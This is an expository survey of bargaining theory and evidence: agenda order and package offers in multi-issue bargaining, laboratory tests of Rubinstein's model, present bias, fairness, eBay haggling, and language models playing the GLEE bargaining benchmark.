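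In and Serrano (2003), in *Agenda restrictions in multi-issue bargaining (II)*, find the exact conditions under which this procedure has a single equilibrium agreement. According to Tiedemann, they show that Inderst's finding, that the players will make package offers, extends to a wider class of payoffs. X and Y meet the conditions, as the rising sequence of payoffs shows. But the result doesn't hold for every set of categories, which fits Inderst's warning about several equilibria.

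The freedom to offer a package deal is therefore valuable even to players who use it only as a threat. A chair who insists on settling one item at a time may keep the meeting orderly, but she also rules out the offer that would make a long stalemate irrational.

However, Tiedemann reports a result by Weinberger (2000) that letting the responder accept part of a package and reject the rest can lead to inefficient equilibria. The proposer gives up one category only in exchange for another, but the responder may accept the first and refuse to give up the second.

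### A pause between categories

People usually need some time to move from one subject to the next. Flamini (2007), in *Best Agendas in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, adds a small delay between categories to the game in which each offer covers one category. She finds a single equilibrium, in which the players start with the most important category.

The more valuable category goes first because the pause reduces the value of whatever is settled after it. Suppose both players value X at 2 and Y at 1, and the pause lowers the value of the second one by a tenth. The two categories are worth 2.9 in total if they start with X and 2.8 if they start with Y. Without a pause, neither player would care which came first.

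The result is narrower than it sounds. In her earlier note, Flamini lets player 1 value X at a and player 2 value it at b, with a larger than b, while both value Y at 1. Let α be the fraction of its value that the second category keeps after the pause. Her proof of a single equilibrium requires that

b > a(1 + δ(1 − α)) / (a(1 − α)(1 + δ) + α).

If a is 2 and the discount factor per round is 0.99, a pause that loses the players 5 per cent settles the order of the categories only if b is above 1.83. For a loss of 10 per cent, b must be above 1.69, and for 20 per cent, above 1.50. The smaller the loss, the closer the two players' values have to be. If they disagree about which category matters more, as the two companies do, several equilibria can remain.

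A pause also changes how much a player gains from being patient. Flamini's *Strategic Effects and Incentives in Multi-issue Bargaining Games* lets the factor α differ between the players, and in *First Things First?* she suggests that α can also stand for a player's belief about whether the talks will continue after the first deal. Suppose both players value the two categories equally and the rounds are very short. Player 1 discounts at 10 per cent a year and player 2 at 5 per cent, and player 2 believes there is a 90 per cent chance that they will go on to Y.

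If player 1 puts that chance at 80 per cent, he gets 0.378 of X and expects 0.644 in total. If he becomes as hopeful as player 2, he expects only 0.633. He is keener to reach Y, so he gives up more of X, and because he is the less patient player, he gives up too much. A more patient player would gain from becoming more hopeful.

### Easy or hard questions first

Negotiators often advise starting with the easy questions to build trust, though some prefer to start with the hardest to look tough. The better order depends partly on what makes a question hard.

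A refusal on that category may end the talks altogether. In both of these papers, Flamini assumes that the players collect their shares of each category as soon as they agree on it. If the dangerous category comes first, every refusal also puts the safe one at risk. If it comes last, the players have already collected their shares of the safe one. In *Strategic Effects*, she proves that two equally patient players with mirror-image values never both prefer to start with the dangerous category, however important it is. They may disagree about the order, but if they agree, they leave it until last. She cites a remark by Winter that Israel and the Palestinians would do better to leave the status of Jerusalem until the end. Winter's general conclusion in *Negotiations in multi-issue committees* (1997), though, is that the most important question should come first. Flamini's work on pauses reaches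 the same conclusion, but Winter uses a different model, in which time plays no part.

An issue can also be hard to settle because one side doesn't know what it is worth to the other. In Busch and Horstmann's model, a buyer bargains with a seller over two goods. Both know that good X is worth $1 to the buyer, but only the buyer knows whether good Y is worth more or less than $1. A buyer who values Y at less than $1 would like to prove it, because the seller would then accept a lower price.

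A buyer who places a low value on Y can prove it by settling one good at a time. He offers a generous price for X alone, and the seller makes up for it with a low price for Y a round later. A buyer who values Y highly loses more from the delay, so he wouldn't make the same offer. The low-value buyer settles the goods separately when the seller starts out fairly sure that he values Y highly. If the seller already thinks he probably doesn't, he does better by offering to buy both goods as a package.

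The payout rule determines which good comes first. If the two sides trade each good as soon as they agree on its price, they start with X. Proving something about Y is useless once its price is settled, because the price of X doesn't depend on it. If they trade only when they have agreed on both goods, the seller's beliefs matter until the end. The buyer's opening concession has to be large, so when the order matters, they start with the good that is worth more. When the buyer would prove his type this way under either payout rule, both sides prefer to trade each good as they agree, because the buyer then gives up less to prove it.

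Busch and Horstmann get these precise answers by placing restrictions on what the seller may conclude from unexpected offers. Without them, the game has a great many equilibria, so their advice applies to sellers whose conclusions are sensible by this standard.

Settling the categories one at a time can also repeat the delay caused by not knowing the other side's preferences. In the game with a deadline studied by Fatima and colleagues, a package may take five rounds when there are three possible opponents. If the players instead settle groups of categories in turn, each group may take five rounds.

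### When a partial offer makes sense

In *Bargaining Piecemeal or All at Once?*, Lang and Rosenthal (2001) conclude that, in realistic settings, a player who is free to offer a package can do better by making an offer on only some of the categories. They also conclude that requiring every offer to cover all the categories may hurt one player or both.

Tiedemann finds their result surprising and notes that it depends strongly on a non-concave frontier. In the example with X and Y, the frontier for packages is concave, so player 1 can't gain by leaving something out. The frontier could be non-concave if, for instance, the players couldn't divide one of the categories. The case for partial offers is therefore weak when the players can divide everything finely and add up their gains, and stronger otherwise.

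### A category that arrives later

Partial agreements also make sense if one category isn't available yet. Acharya and Ortner study two players who can divide X today, while Y will arrive at some unknown time. In each round, a coin toss decides who makes the offer. Like the two companies, the players prefer opposite categories, and each values the less preferred one at r, a number below 1. They can consume part of X and save the rest, but they can't commit to a division of Y before it arrives.

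The best plan would be for player 1 to consume all of X immediately and promise player 2 all of Y. But his promise wouldn't bind him. When Y arrived, he would bargain over it as a single pie and get half on average. Player 2 knows this, so she won't give up X for a promise.

Saving some of X solves part of the problem, because the players can trade the saved X for Y as soon as Y arrives. Suppose r is 1/2, the discount factor is 0.9, and Y has an even chance of arriving in each round. For each tenth of X that they save, up to a limit, player 1 gets that tenth when Y arrives and gives up a tenth of Y on average. He gains 0.05 and player 2 gains 0.1, which are worth 0.041 and 0.082 today after discounting for the wait. If they had split that tenth of X evenly and consumed it at once, he would have got 0.05 and she 0.025.

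Saving is therefore much better for her and slightly worse for him, and she can compensate him with more of the X that they consume today. He gets about 77 per cent of that X on average. He can ask for so much because he will get most of whatever X is left when Y arrives, so he can hold out.

The benefit of saving falls when the saved share reaches rδ/(2 − δ), which is 0.41 here. With that much X left, player 1 gets none of Y if player 2 makes the offer, so he has nothing more to give her in exchange for extra X. Saving more helps only when he makes the offer, and that gain isn't worth the wait. The players therefore consume 59 per cent of X in the first round and the rest when Y arrives and they divide it. Acharya and Ortner prove that the equilibrium payoffs are unique, so this delay doesn't depend on threats or on what the players expect.

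The players save part of X only if the chance p that Y arrives in the next round is high enough:

p > ((1 − δ)/δ) × 2r²/(1 − r²).

In the example, any chance above 7.4 per cent is enough. The threshold rises if the players are less patient or their preferences are more alike. If r were 0.9, the chance would have to be above 94.7 per cent, so with an even chance they would consume all of X at once and divide Y when it came.

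The share of X that the players save grows in proportion to the size of Y, the second pie. If Y is at least 2.44 times as large as X, they save all of X until Y arrives. If the rules force them to either consume all of X now or save all of it, some players who would have saved part of it save nothing.

The waste arises only because the players cannot make a binding deal about Y. If they could, they would in effect bargain over both pies together and agree on the division of both in the first round.

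## Do people bargain as the model predicts?

People follow the direction of the model's predictions more closely than its numbers. In laboratory games, they usually settle within a round or two, and the player who makes the first offer gets a little more than half. In the best-designed test, the more patient player also did a little better. The theory often predicts lopsided splits, but most offers stay close to half even then.

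### How a laboratory imitates waiting

A laboratory session lasts an hour or two, which creates two problems for testing Rubinstein's game. Players lose little by waiting a minute for the next round, and the session has to end even though the game must not have a known last round.

Most experimenters solve the first problem with a shrinking pie. The players divide tokens, and each refusal lowers a token's value, for instance from 10 cents to 9 cents if the discount factor is 0.9. Tokens can lose value at different rates for the two players, so the experimenter can set unequal discount factors exactly. Other experimenters have a computer end the game with a fixed probability after each refusal. If that probability is 0.1, a player who doesn't mind risk values a share next round at 0.9 of the same share now. This also solves the second problem, because the players never know which round will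 be the last. But a breakdown ends the game for both players, so this method gives them the same discount factor. Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal (1990), in *Effects of fixed costs in two-person sequential bargaining*, reproduced the other kind of impatience in Rubinstein's paper by charging players a fixed cost per round.

In all these experiments, as Kim and colleagues point out, everyone collects their money at the end of the session. Calculating that 9 cents is less than 10 may feel quite different from wanting money today instead of next month. Shrinking the pie at a constant rate also builds exponential discounting (a constant discount factor) into the game, so the results can't show whether people discount that way. These methods test how people bargain when the experimenter imposes a cost of delay, but not whether people's own impatience has the same effect.

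### Games with a deadline

The simplest tests use two or three rounds, where backward induction gives an exact prediction. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986), in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, found that in each game most opening players made the same offer, but neither Rubinstein's theory nor an even split explained it.

In *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, Heggedal and McKay (2024) compared three ways of making refusals costly. They first repeated a 1989 experiment by Ochs and Roth in which the pie shrank after each refusal. In a second version, each refusal delayed the real payment by a week or a month, though the bargaining took only minutes. In these two versions, 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen played ten games each. In a third version, run online, 100 people had to wait a week between rounds. The table shows the opening offer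 as a percentage of the pie.

| Cost of a refusal | Rounds | Predicted offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie shrinks to 0.6 for proposer, 0.4 for responder | 3 | 16 | 43.4 |
| Pie shrinks to 0.6 for proposer, 0.4 for responder | 2 | 40 | 42.3 |
| Pie shrinks to 0.6 for both | 2 | 60 | 45.4 |
| Payment a week later for proposer, a month for responder | 3 | 10.9 | 44.5 |
| Payment a week later for proposer, a month for responder | 2 | 83.6 | 46.4 |
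| Payment a week later for both | 2 | 87.0 | 49.5 |
| A week's wait before the next round | 3 | 9.5 | 44.4 |
| A week's wait before the next round | 2 | 89.3 | 45.6 |

The predicted offers range from about 10 to 89 per cent of the pie, but the average offers range only from 42 to 50. Adding a third round gives the last offer to the player who opened, which should sharply reduce the first offer, but it made no significant difference under any of the three methods. A more patient responder got about three percentage points more, a difference that was significant in two of the four statistical tests for each method that allowed the comparison. Offers were close to the prediction when it was 40 per cent, but they were almost the same when it was 16.

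Responders also refused offers that a selfish player would take. They turned down 12 to 23 per cent of first offers when refusals shrank the pie and 28 to 36 per cent when they delayed payment. The online version is weaker evidence, because about half the participants dropped out and the computer answered for them.

These games test whether people reason backwards from a last round. Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) call the laboratory evidence "firmly hostile" to that idea in *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*. They argue that this doesn't necessarily refute Rubinstein's model, because players could find its equilibrium by trial and error if they assumed that tomorrow would resemble today.

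### Games without a deadline

Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990), in *Two-person bargaining behavior in fixed discounting factors games with infinite horizon*, had players bargain over a shrinking pie with no last round. Heggedal and McKay count this among the experiments in which offers did not respond to the players' discount factors. In those experiments, the most common offer was an even split, and some players rejected offers of less than half.

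Binmore and Swierzbinski are more positive about games between equally patient players, reporting that Rubinstein's theory has done rather well there against older approaches. But these games are a weak test, because the theory predicts something close to an even split, which is also the fair outcome.

In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (2007), Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson gave their players unequal discount factors. Player 1 also had to give up two units of money for each unit player 2 received, and both (4, 4) and (8, 2) were efficient agreements. A coin toss chose the proposer in each round, which doesn't change the theory much. The model predicts average payoffs of (8, 2) when player 1's discount factor is 0.9 and player 2's is 0.8, and (4, 4) when the discount factors are swapped.

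Each person first played eight practice games against a computer programmed to get them used to one of these two outcomes. They then played 16 games against other people, with a new opponent each time.

| Outcome in practice games | Model's prediction | Later agreements between people |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | Stayed near (4, 4) |
| (8, 2) | (4, 4) | Moved steadily towards (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | (8, 2) | Moved little or not at all |
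| (8, 2) | (8, 2) | Began near (7, 2.5) and moved little or not at all |

The (4, 4) result in the second row fits the theory, but it is also the equal split. Where the model predicted an unequal outcome, people didn't move towards it. Yet a simple taste for equality doesn't explain the last row, in which player 1 went on getting almost three times as much as player 2. People were also influenced by what they had got used to and by their role. Proposers always recognized that they had an advantage and asked for more on average.

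The three economists concluded that learning, rationality and fairness all influence the outcome. They could predict fairly well whether an opening proposal would be above or below the previous agreement by assuming people respond as well as they can to recent deals. They had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers to predict the size of the difference.

Binmore and Swierzbinski argue that the theory needs only a small change. In their version of Rubinstein's game, half of the players begin by insisting on the split they are used to, and after each refusal some of them start to bargain strategically. The equilibria of this game closely resemble the data. However, they chose the numbers to fit the results, assuming that a player used to the even split has a 60 per cent chance of still insisting on it after a refusal, while a player used to an unequal split has only a 20 per cent chance.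 The exercise shows that a small departure from the theory could produce this behaviour, but it doesn't test whether one did.

### Fairness, and where the fault may lie

The usual objection to the theory is that people care about fairness as well as money. The best evidence for this comes from the take-it-or-leave-it game, in which the theory predicts that the proposer will take nearly everything. The most common offer is half, and Binmore and Swierzbinski report that this holds when the stakes are large and when people play repeatedly against new opponents.

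In their lecture notes, Osborne and Rubinstein accept that most people don't behave as the model predicts, but they blame the payoffs it assumes more than subgame-perfect equilibrium. Many experimental results lie around an even split or a two-to-one split, and either could be the proposer's best offer given his own sense of fairness and what the responder would find unacceptable.

Suppose, for example, that player 2 values an offer at her own share minus the amount by which player 1's share exceeds it. If he offers her a third, the gap is also a third, so the offer is worth nothing to her, and she refuses anything less. A selfish player 1 therefore offers exactly a third and keeps two-thirds. This is still a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because her resentment of unequal shares is part of her payoffs and makes her threat to refuse credible.

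The reply is logically sound, but if we may choose the players' preferences after seeing their offers, almost any offer will fit. The reply is informative only if the same preferences also predict what people do in other games, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Binmore and Swierzbinski cite a 2002 experiment in which backward induction performed badly even assuming that players care about each other's payoffs. They also point out that behaviour in their own experiment changed too much with practice and experience for a fixed taste for fairness to explain it.

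Their alternative explanation is that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory and give them up slowly. They cite a 1995 simulation by Binmore, Gale and Samuelson, in which a large population learned by trial and error to divide $40 in the take-it-or-leave-it game. The population began near a split of $7 for the proposer and $33 for the responder, took about 5,000 periods to move significantly, and ended at $30 for the proposer and $10 for the responder. Experiments often allow about ten games for learning, so a habit could easily look like a permanent preference. But the simulation's parameters were chosen to produce the final split, so only its slowness is informative, and even that depends on the learning rule.

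Navarro and Veszteg (2020) write that bargaining research still lacks a consensus after more than half a century. Some economists hold that the results are essentially in line with game theory, while others attribute them to social preferences.

### Delaying real payments

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of patience without settling this dispute. They randomly assigned people different payment schedules and compared how the groups bargained, rather than trying to predict exact shares. Because assignment was random, the groups should have had the same sense of fairness on average, so any systematic difference in how they bargained should come from the schedules.

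Their players were 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, who bargained over $50 in Rubinstein's game. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal delayed a player's payment by either a week or a month, and both players knew both delays. Each refusal also carried a 25 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing for either player. Each student played ten games against changing opponents, and the experimenters paid out one of them, chosen at random, through a payment app. The longest actual delay was seven months.

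They compared three pairings:

- In the first, a refusal delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month. An immediate agreement paid both players on the same day.
- The second was the same except that every payment, including one from an immediate agreement, came a further week later.
- In the third, a refusal cost both players a week, but one of them also had to wait an extra week for every payment.

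In the first pairing, the more patient players, who faced weekly delays, opened by demanding an average of 54.1 per cent of the money, compared with 52.1 per cent for players with monthly delays. The difference grew with experience, to 54.7 against 51.5 per cent in the last five games, and was highly significant across the whole range of demands. It also held among accepted offers, so the players with weekly delays weren't just asking for more and being refused. In the second pairing, both kinds of player demanded 53.2 per cent.

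The third pairing tests exponential discounting. If a player's discount factor is constant, delaying every payment by an extra week multiplies all her payoffs by the same number and can't change her choices. The players should therefore bargain as equals. But those with the extra week demanded 53.3 per cent and those without it 51.9, a difference that was also highly significant.

Present bias explains it. When a player who would be paid today refuses an offer, she exchanges money now for money next week. This hurts more than exchanging money next week for money the week after, as a player with the extra week does. The player with the extra week can therefore hold out for a better offer, and her opponent seems to have known it. Heggedal and McKay's students showed the same bias when choosing between payments. On average they valued money a week away at 0.87 of its face value and money a month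 away at 0.836. With a constant weekly factor of 0.87, money four weeks away would be worth only 0.57 of its face value.

Fairness is another possible explanation for the third pairing. If one player receives her half of the pie a week after the other, some players may have thought it fair to compensate her for the wait. Kim and colleagues doubt that this accounts for the whole difference. If it did, many of the players who would be paid at once should have offered their opponent more than half, but just under 9 per cent did so in the first five games and 4 per cent in the last five.

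These effects are small. Kim and colleagues could not calculate exact predictions because they didn't know how each student discounted, but Heggedal and McKay's averages allow a rough comparison. The next table shows what the model predicts from these averages for players who have a present bias, care only about money and don't mind risk. The predictions account for the 25 per cent chance that the game ends after a refusal.

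| Pairing | Opening player | Predicted demand (%) | Average demand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week against month | Weekly delays | 65.6 | 54.1 |
| Week against month | Monthly delays | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| Week against month, extra week for both | Weekly delays | 61.0 | 53.2 |
| Week against month, extra week for both | Monthly delays | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Week against week, extra week for one | Without the extra week | 57.5 | 51.9 |
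| Week against week, extra week for one | With the extra week | 62.5 | 53.3 |

In the first and third pairings, the player predicted to ask for more did so, but the gap was less than half the predicted size. Opening demands were also too low throughout. In the model, even players who don't discount the future can demand 57 per cent, because a refusal carries a 25 per cent risk of ending the game, but about half of all opening proposals were even splits.

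The fourth and fifth rows are harder to explain. In both, the player faces an opponent with weekly delays and an extra week. The player whose own delays are monthly is the less patient of the two and should ask for less, but he asked for more. Kim and colleagues suggest that impatience may fall gradually further into the future, instead of dropping once after the first week, but they treat this as tentative because it rests on comparing people from different sessions. They also offer a simpler explanation for the missing advantage in the second pairing, that the extra week made the difference between the schedules less obvious and pushed everyone towards the safe even split.

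The model also predicts immediate agreement. Players accepted about 75 per cent of first offers, and roughly 90 per cent of games ended in a deal before the computer stopped them. Deals took 1.3 rounds on average. Some refusals are unsurprising, because the students knew each other's payment schedules but not how much their opponent minded waiting.

That uncertainty may also explain an earlier failure. In 2001 Manzini ran the only previous bargaining experiment with real payment delays. She measured each person's discount factor beforehand and told it to their opponent, but opening offers were basically unrelated to these discount factors. Kim and colleagues measured the discounting of some of their own students after the games and also found only weak links with how they had bargained. Offers responded instead to a difference in delay that both players could plainly see. It is therefore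 safer to say that visible patience is a source of bargaining power than to say this of patience in general.

A large gap in the design is that everyone bargained within an hour and a half, so nobody had a chance to change their mind between rounds, as a present-biased person might in talks that last for months.

### One deal or several

The theory favours package offers when the pie has several categories. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024) tested how much such offers help with 510 participants in Valencia. A buyer and a seller bargained over three items, each with a random value to the buyer and a random cost to the seller between 0 and 33. About half the items were worth trading. Players could make offers at any time. After the first minute, there was a 4 per cent chance every ten seconds that the computer would end the talks.

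In some sessions players could offer a price for any bundle of items, and in others only for one item at a time. Some players knew only their own values or costs, others also knew the total gain available from all three items, and a third group knew everything.

Knowing the total helps in theory only if bundles are allowed. Suppose a buyer values each of three items at $50, the seller's costs are $40, $90 and $40, and both know that the total gain is $20. The buyer can offer $30 for any one item, $80 for any two and $130 for all three. Each offer would leave him with exactly $20. The seller can accept only $80 for the two cheap items without making a loss, so the buyer finds the right deal without knowing any of her costs. (She breaks even here because he makes a single final offer. If they alternated, she would get a share of the $20.)

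The experimenters looked at items with a gain of 8 or less, which are the ones that uncertainty should prevent people from trading.

| Information | Offers allowed | Small-gain items traded |
|---|---|---|
| Own values or costs only | Both kinds combined | 57% |
| Total gain also known | One item at a time | 54% |
| Total gain also known | Bundles | 72% |
| Everything known | Both kinds combined | 81% |

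Bundles raised the success rate from 54 to 72 per cent when the players knew the total, and the whole improvement came from cases in which more than one item was worth trading. Both sides in the Valencia experiment valued money equally, and the bundles helped them discover which items to trade, whereas in Rubinstein's game the gain comes from swapping one category for another. When the players already knew everything, bundles made no significant difference to the success rate. The experiment supports using package offers when players lack information, but it doesn't test the argument about swapping.

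The players also could have used bundles better. They tended to start with offers on single items and turn to bundles later, and they demanded a larger share in bundles. In the sessions where they knew the total gain, they demanded on average about 52 per cent of it in offers for one item and about 78 per cent in offers for all three, whereas the theory predicts a constant share.

More information could also make deals less likely. For items with a gain above 15, players who knew only their own values or costs reached a deal 91 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who knew everything. Bochet and colleagues attribute this to brinkmanship and to disagreement about fairness. People who can see the whole gain can quarrel over their share of it. Players who proposed to keep more than half in a separate take-it-or-leave-it game also reached fewer deals in the main experiment.

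### Haggling on eBay

Field data come from real buyers and sellers, but researchers can't control what these people know. The largest study is *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* by Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020), which covers about 25 million listings on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers exchange price offers. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's model predicts, and the rest ended in a later agreement or no agreement.

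The failures don't refute the model, because an eBay seller doesn't know what the buyer would pay, and there may be no price that suits both. Heggedal and McKay summarize the study as consistent with a theory of bargaining under incomplete information, but say it also shows signs of reciprocity that such theories don't explain. Kim and colleagues consider the field evidence on patience indirect and at best weakly favourable.

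The clearest departure from theory is that bargainers often propose the midpoint between the other side's latest offer and their own previous one. Bochet and colleagues found the same habit among players in Valencia, who also took turns making offers although no rule required it. They cite a study by Keniston and others that found bargainers splitting the difference in this way in negotiations over used cars, houses and trade tariffs. So people do seem to adopt the alternating offers that Rubinstein assumed, but they don't make the offers his model predicts.

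Suppose a seller asks for $100 and a buyer offers $60. If each then always proposes the midpoint of the last two offers, the next offers are $80, $70, $75 and $72.50, and they approach $73.33. In general, the final price is a third of the first ask plus two-thirds of the first reply. It depends only on the two opening offers, not on the players' discount factors. This habit of splitting the difference also explains why offers converge gradually, which Rubinstein's game could explain only with a near-future bias or a similar complication.

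### Language models at the table

In the GLEE benchmark, language models, people and programs play a version of the game with alternating offers, discount factors and written messages. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used 1,788 decisions by people who accepted or rejected offers without knowing that they came from a language model. It compared how well language models predicted these decisions before and after the training that makes them helpful and agreeable. The models predicted better before that training in 75 of 79 comparisons. The advantage appeared only in later rounds, once the two sides had a history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training teaches models how people think one should behave, which makes them worse at predicting how people do behave after a few refusals.

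Equilibrium play did badly in a competition built on GLEE. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a program that kept its demands close to what opponents had been accepting. The study replayed 4,000 of the program's bargaining games from each of three periods, using different strategies in its place. A version that relied on equilibrium alone scored about 25 percentile points lower than the original, and one that always proposed an even split scored about 14 points lower. Many of these replays required guessing how the opponent would have replied. In those where the records determined every reply, both versions scored between 5 and 9 points lower. The scores reflect how well a player did compared with others in the same position, so they don't measure only money earned.

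The opponents' acceptance rules show why. When the program's discount factor was 0.95, the typical AI opponent would accept no less than 0.28 of the pie if its own discount factor was 0.8, and no less than about 0.51 if it was 1. Rubinstein's formula for a game without a deadline gives 0.17 and the whole pie, respectively. More patient opponents again held out for more, as predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the formula. Opponents were also especially likely to accept an even split. In one group of games, they accepted 83 per cent of opening offers of exactly half but only 61 per cent of offers of 0.48.

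Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, had similar trouble with an agent that used Rubinstein's formula and estimated the opponent's discount factor from its offers. When a discount factor was close to 1, the formula made the agent demand everything or nothing, so he limited its demands to between 30 and 70 per cent of the pie. In one case, a single erratic demand raised the agent's estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.819 to 0.92, and the agent replaced a fair opening offer with a large concession. Players in Rubinstein's model know each other's discount factors, so they don't have to work out whether a high demand comes from patience or stubbornness.
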